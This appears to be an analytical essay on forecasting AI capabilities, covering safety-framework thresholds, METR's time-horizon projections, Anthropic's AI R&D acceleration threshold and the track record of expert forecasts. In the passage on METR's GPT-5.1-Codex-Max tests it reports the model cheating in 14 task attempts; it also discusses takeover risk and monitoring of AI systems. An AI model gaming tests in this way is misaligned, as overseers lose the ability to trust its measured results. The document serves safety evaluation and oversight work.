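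Measure 1.1 lists the estimate among the materials the company uses to decide, under Commitment 4, whether the risk from a model is acceptable, but the estimate doesn't allow or forbid anything by itself. To decide, the company assesses the model it has. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. So a forecast that the next tier is two months away needn't stop the company from releasing a model that is below that tier today. The estimate is closer to advice, for the company and for the EU's AI Office, about how soon the next safeguards have to be ready.

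The forecast has a larger role in METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code. Under the template, the developer also considers a model's "projected trajectory" and doesn't proceed if the risks are unacceptable "or may soon be". This makes the forecast a gate, but the template doesn't define "soon", so the developer chooses how far ahead to look.

The template also has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until the next tier. Suppose a company fills in 4, 10 and 30 months for hacking, and the security it would need takes 9 months to build. Going by the median, a company that starts work today will finish a month early. But the percentiles imply a chance of nearly one half that the tier is reached within 9 months, before the security is ready. Publishing only the median would hide this risk.

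Percentiles also make it possible to check calibration. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the tiers should arrive before their 10th percentile, half before the median and a tenth after the 90th. If ten companies each gave estimates for the four risks that the Code singles out (hacking, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation), about four of the 40 tiers should arrive before their 10th percentile. These 40 forecasts would be weaker evidence than 40 independent ones, because an advance that surprises one company will probably surprise the others.

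Companies also partly control whether their forecasts come true. A model may reach a tier later than forecast because the forecast was poor, because the company postponed a training run, or because it redefined the tier. Measure 1.3 requires a list of changes with every new version of a framework, which would help to distinguish these causes, but Measure 1.1 doesn't require companies to compare their old estimates with what happened. The AI Office would be the obvious body to make that comparison, but the experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and recommended a foresight unit.

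A company has less reason to skew these estimates than a German bank had to skew its default probabilities, because forecasting a distant date doesn't directly save the company money. A distant date could still make slow preparation look reasonable.

### Forecasts inside company policies

Developers test models during training as well as at the end, and usually space the tests by "effective compute", which counts both training computation and algorithmic improvements. METR's template suggests testing at every doubling. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase. In 2024 Google DeepMind set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further tuning.

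A company that chooses an interval like this is forecasting that a model can't go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests. Suppose scores on some test rise by 10 points with each doubling. They can then rise 20 points during a fourfold increase and about 26 during a sixfold one, so a company that tests at the longer interval needs a warning level at least 26 points below the dangerous one. If a new training method raises the gain to 15 points per doubling, scores can rise 39 points over the same sixfold interval, and a model could pass both the warning level and the dangerous level between tests. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework defines its alert thresholds as levels that flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

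OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models at the "High" capability level, so OpenAI could test a finished model to see whether it needed them. Models at the "Critical" level also needed safeguards during development, so OpenAI would have to forecast that a model was going to reach that level.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the current policy separates the measures Anthropic itself plans to take from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. A forecast that Anthropic will soon cross a threshold therefore starts preparations, but doesn't oblige it to stop training.

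### Six months ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR tested it and used the results to judge whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous over the following six months. It assessed whether a model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or acquire money and computers and keep itself running without human help. A model with either ability could exist inside a company before release, so testing each model at release might be too late. METR therefore tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models could be by the spring.

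METR measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. It gave the model 170 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, and fitted a curve of success rate against task length. The estimated 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 80% time horizon was only about 30 minutes.

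METR forecast future time horizons with a bootstrap, redrawing its data at random many times. Each redraw gave a slightly different time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the previous years. METR extended each time horizon into the future at the growth rate from the same redraw, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it then took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one redraw in forty exceeded.

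This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR added that most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its bound.

These figures can be roughly derived from METR's earlier finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run, and about every four months more recently. The 60 days plus the five months from November to April make about seven months of growth.

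| Time horizon at the start | After 7 months, doubling every 7 months | After 7 months, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 15 min (bottom of the interval) | 2 h 30 min | 4 h 12 min |
| 2 h 42 min (best estimate) | 5 h 24 min | 9 h 05 min |
| 5 h 50 min (top of the interval) | 11 h 40 min | 19 h 37 min |

Only the fastest growth combined with the highest starting point comes close to 20 hours, and few redraws have both. The 60 days matter less than the growth rate, multiplying the result by about 1.2 on the slower trend and 1.4 on the faster one. METR chose the figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and later received confidential information that it took as support for the 20-hour bound.

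### From hours to danger

METR still had to argue that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be safe enough, because a time horizon isn't a probability of harm. Such a model would fail about half of the time at tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and more often at longer ones. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would probably be about a quarter as long. METR also noted that people have to read and correct what a model writes. If checking code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, a model that only does the writing can't make programmers ten times as fast. Earlier models had also done worse in messy real settings than on METR's tasks. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low, provided the trend held.

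That argument is reasonable, but it rests on judgement. There is no record of whether models with 20-hour horizons turned out to be safe or dangerous, so nobody can say how often such conclusions are right.

The starting figure was also less certain than its interval suggests. METR found 14 attempts in which the model had cheated and counted them as failures. It also found seven tasks with faults that may have caused unfair failures. Counting the cheating as success and dropping those tasks would have given a time horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. Another seven months of growth from that upper limit would easily pass 20 hours. METR had good reasons for its choice, since cheating doesn't demonstrate ability, and it had looked for faults only in failed attempts, which biases the correction upwards. Still, the bound depended on that choice as well as on the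 trend.

The test was running out of hard tasks. METR imagined a composite model that matched the best real model's result on each task, and estimated its time horizon at about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR says even these figures are generous, because the composite uses the luckiest model's result on each task. The suite could therefore show that a model's time horizon was well below 20 hours, but it might not have shown clearly that a model had passed 20 hours.

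METR also relied on several statements from OpenAI without verifying them, such as the statement that OpenAI hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning.

### What the next models scored

METR's later results for Anthropic's models went up quickly.

| Model | Company | Released or announced | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
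| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | about 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 16 h (interval 8.5 to 55 h) |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the figure for Opus 4.5, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the one for Opus 4.6. By April, the best estimate for one company's model was above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had called a worst case.

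The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't refute it. In the month OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Opus 4.5 already had a longer time horizon, so Anthropic's models started from a higher point. METR also changed its test in between. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the 2026 version has more long tasks and drops some flawed ones, and it produced estimates of faster growth than the earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months. Some of the apparent jump may come from the new tasks.

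Measurement had become very uncertain by then. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest. Before METR measured Mythos Preview, outsiders tried to infer its time horizon from Anthropic's own figures. Forecasting AI Futures estimated 87 hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 and noted that the longest task in the suite took 30 hours. A company with a threshold of, say, 20 hours would have learned little from either estimate except that it should already have the safeguards in place.

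Even if METR's projection had been for Anthropic, it would have been hard to score. One case can't confirm a bound at the 97.5th percentile, just as one winter couldn't confirm Austin's 95% guarantee. The projection also assumed that the trend would not break, so a model above the bound might mean either that the method was bad or that the trend had broken. Epidemic modellers could check separately whether a new variant had arrived. A compute scale-up can also be checked this way if the developer shares the figures, but people usually recognise a breakthrough in algorithms by the jump in results.

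METR had noticed a similar problem in its own earlier work. It had judged that "incremental" development beyond GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, was safe, and had defined incremental as a gain in ability no larger than the previous one. A surprisingly large gain would have fallen outside that definition, so it could not have shown the judgement to be wrong. For the newer assessment, METR specified six months of development and said that forecasts should start from inputs such as time and computing power.

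Whether the trend broke depends partly on where one starts counting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced these models in September 2024, so some of the acceleration was already in the data that METR extended.

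### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which the company can cross in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, according to Zinner, is to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

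Anthropic's early evidence on the risks from automated R&D came largely from its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought that a survey about how staff used the models provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended that Anthropic also report measures that would show a change earlier.

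Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its research was significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. By August the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that better models no longer got noticeably better scores.

METR then spent eleven weeks on the question inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

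In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models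 to the tests less than its competitors do.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A year earlier, METR had treated a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers as a sign of serious danger. If the self-reports were accurate, some staff had passed that threshold, while the company's measured progress had only doubled. METR called the self-reports hard to interpret. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

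### Who saw it coming

Several close observers had expected a much smaller acceleration. METR wrote that a substantial one would have been surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends on ever more computing power. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the AI-driven part of the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

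thezvi was not surprised, and had some public evidence to point to. Six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one of its models, and the figure in another such document was about 1.7. But the case for a sustained change in pace, as opposed to a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, depended on models that Anthropic had not released. METR had scores for three of them. Anyone working from public models alone could reasonably have believed that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed.

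Comparing a forecast with one made by an outsider, as Frankel and Schreger did for European budgets, works only if the outsider has much the same data. Outsiders don't have such data on a developer's unreleased models unless the developer gives them access.

Anthropic gave METR access but decided what METR could publish. The full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence behind them. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

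Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, the evidence for the forecast is itself performative, because publishing it would speed up the progress that the forecast describes. A company that only wanted to keep its methods secret could make the same argument, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

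### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR, but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. METR had been more cautious about the models of 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't.

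Anthropic was only just below its threshold. Its public August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public figure was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

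The October estimate is also inconclusive. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2, before allowing for other ways of doing the analysis. On that evidence, a company would treat the threshold as crossed if it wanted to be safe, but not if it required a crossing to be more likely than not. Anthropic attaches no probability to "observe" or "expect" in the wording that Zinner quotes.

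The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic has to compare its pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it had seen without that help. METR used Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, that baseline is too high and the real acceleration is larger. If Anthropic's progress over that period was unusually slow, which METR thinks possible, the baseline is too low.

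In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, Anthropic was moving faster but had not doubled its sustained pace. The graph has too few points to distinguish this from a sustained doubling, and Anthropic withheld figures that might help.

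METR's 80% matters less for whether Anthropic's threshold is met than for what happens next. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone made research about 1.7 times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. The threshold doesn't require AI alone to double the speed, only that progress double in total, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the doubling. AI's share affects what happens next because faster research produces better models, which may speed up research again, while the effect of hiring more researchers doesn't compound in that way.

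### Met by expectation

Anthropic's public position changed quickly while it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus, the document a company gives to investors.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | it had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
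| 9 November | its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (in the model's documentation) |
| 10 November | it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based the second decision on a forecast. Zinner explains that the policy allows this because test scores are lagging indicators. By the time they show that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is finished and it is too late to prepare. As with the Federal Reserve's inflation condition, though, the people bound by the limit made the projection.

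If crossing a threshold is inconvenient for Anthropic, it decided against its own interest here. But investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic may have had more reason to declare the threshold met in November than it would in an ordinary risk report.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast, because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' results but couldn't publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. If progress in 2027 runs at 1.8 times the old rate, Anthropic could say that the doubling is still to come. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stood against the policy. Outsiders could check a dated estimate with percentiles, of the kind in METR's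 template.

Acting on a forecast is meant to give a developer time to put safeguards in place. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have specific steps in place by the time it reached the threshold, to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. Under the policy, Anthropic intends to record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans deeper checks of whether its models behave as intended. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. If its models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the forecast came almost four months afterwards.

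## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Many forecasters of AI capability have published dates and numbers, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

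| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

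A forecaster can give the actual result a low probability without having made a mistake. If she spreads her forecast evenly over ten score ranges, for example, she gives 10% to whichever one comes up. But all four results came faster than the forecasters expected, which is a sign of error.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, so they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

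In 2025 the institute asked biologists and superforecasters when an AI system would match a top team of human experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most expected this to take several years, but OpenAI's o3 model had probably done it already. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

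This error mattered because the forecasters thought the milestone would raise the risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe. The median biologist put that risk at 0.3% a year without the milestone and 1.5% with it. Anyone who planned around the expected date would have used a risk five times too low by the biologists' own estimates.

### A year of benchmark forecasts

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, about AI's capabilities at the end of the year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

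| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
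| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast and two were below. A calibrated median would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time, so the split doesn't suggest a general bias. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

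Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues projected how fast people's ratings of chatbots would rise and estimated the benchmark scores that went with those ratings. They expected the best agents to reach 87% by the beginning of 2026 and agents without special tuning to reach 54%. They warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer, but the best agents fell short of the forecast. According to Epoch AI, 87% is also the share of problems that at least one of the models it had tested could solve, so a model would have had to solve as many problems as all of them combined to reach the forecast.

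The survey's respondents also forecast OpenAI's own risk levels, which is the question closest to a gate. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for hacking from low to medium, and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

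### Extending the time-horizon trend

In March 2025, METR published its two doubling times, seven months over the long run and four months more recently. The leading model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, with a horizon of about one hour. The table shows both rates extended from that starting point, alongside METR's later measurements on its revised set of tasks.

| Model | Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
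|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 50 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2 h 26 min | 4 h 45 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3 h 17 min | 8 h | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 4 h | 11 h 19 min | at least 16 h |

METR was right that time horizons would keep growing exponentially. But forecasts that used the long-run rate were too low by a factor of at least four after 14 months, and even the faster rate was too slow. In 2025, Forecasting AI Futures used the faster rate to forecast an eight-hour horizon around April 2026, but it arrived in February.

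On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from one hour, a task length that doubles every four months reaches 38 hours after 21 months, close to a working week, while one that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours.

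In February 2026, *METR Time Horizons* measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, or growth of ten times a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand one kind of training so quickly. By November there was no sign of a slowdown, though the prediction runs through 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also expected slower growth. It surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

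The median expert's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling every seven months, which is the long-run rate, even though growth had been faster for two years. The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that an eight-hour horizon at 80% success would arrive by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds for models with a 50% horizon of a working week, their 80% horizon is already about eight hours.

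### A changing test

METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks shows how a forecast's score can change after the event. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of an early GPT-4 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
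| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days on the old tasks, and its estimate on the revised tasks falls just inside that range. A forecast of 2 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5's time horizon would have been too high on the old tasks and too low on the revised ones, so a time-horizon forecast needs to state which version of the test will be used to score it.

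Successive doublings of AI time horizons may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as easy for models as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons came from this easier range, so a trend fitted to that growth may not describe what comes later.

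### Cotra's revisions

Several of Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are now old enough to compare with events. In 2020 she estimated when AI would match human abilities in general by forecasting how much computing power it would need and when companies could afford it. Her central estimates were in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but that she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Compounded over five years, that error alone makes the forecast of effective computing power about 65 times too low.

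On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. The longest horizon METR had measured at the time of her forecast was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

About a month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also cited Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once. Her other evidence was that companies had shown groups of AI agents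 writing a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months.

The percentiles she gave in January roughly fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which puts the chance of more than 100 hours at about 1%. If the working week in METR's November update means 40 hours, the result is at her January 80th percentile, and her March guess was at least two and a half times too high. The January error is an ordinary one, since a calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks again by November and the year had several weeks left. Even so, her January forecast may prove better than her March correction.

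### When the hard tasks run out

METR's estimates became less certain just as forecasters most needed them. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter, so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If a model fails some very easy tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon of a strong model.

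In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher tested how much such choices affected the figure for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 h |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | about 8 h (anywhere from 5 to 12) |
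| Tasks that METR has never made public | 7 h 11 min |

Counting more of the easy tasks as solved lowers the estimate by a quarter, even though the model's record would then be strictly better. The times for people to complete the tasks are also rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and about one estimate in five was wrong by a factor of more than four.

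These choices determine whether growth appears to have sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, came out two months earlier and had a horizon of about six hours. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, the horizon had doubled in two months. If it reached 7 hours 11 minutes, the horizon was doubling every seven to eight months, which is close to the long-run rate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

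METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that models had nearly exhausted the revised tasks. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success instead of 50%. That was a good reason to ask the expert panel about the 80% horizon. But the 80% figure is even more sensitive to the choice of curve than the 50% figure, and for recent models other reasonable curves up to double it.

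Even a simple forecast can be hard to score when people disagree about how to measure the result. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in 2025 Nate Silver predicted AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had matched them, which would make Cowen right. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that many questions in the institute's test come with a market price, and that no forecaster had beaten that price after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. Professional forecasters were still narrowly ahead of AI in a Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April 2026.

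### Benchmark tasks and real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about what AI will do in an office. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that time horizons vastly overstate what AI can do with real research tasks. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's work, he calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. In *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, models can by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. That is too fast by METR's measurements, and too fast by a factor of more than 100 by Naam's.

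Part of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the code might work up to ten times faster. If familiarity with the code accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap at OpenAI is about threefold.

The growth rate is harder to explain away. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks.

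| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's formula to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These figures are rough, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, but they are consistent with Naam's finding that reliable performance has improved slowly. Both sides can therefore find support in the same records, because agents are taking on longer tasks almost as fast as the benchmark trend suggests but still fail many short ones.

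OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder ones as the agents improve, the success rates will understate the improvement.

Whether a task has a checkable answer matters too. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

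Some real-world forecasts have been too slow. The AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet AI companies' revenue was nearly double what the respondents forecast. *AI 2027* was too fast on task length but too slow on the pace of research. METR found that this pace had doubled at Anthropic, which thezvi puts several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### Few outcomes with a common cause

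If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent yes-or-no events, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500. Either figure would be very strong evidence of miscalibration.

The four events weren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. If they always happened together, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest probability given to any one of them, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The record would then amount to one surprise, of a size that a well-calibrated forecaster should expect occasionally.

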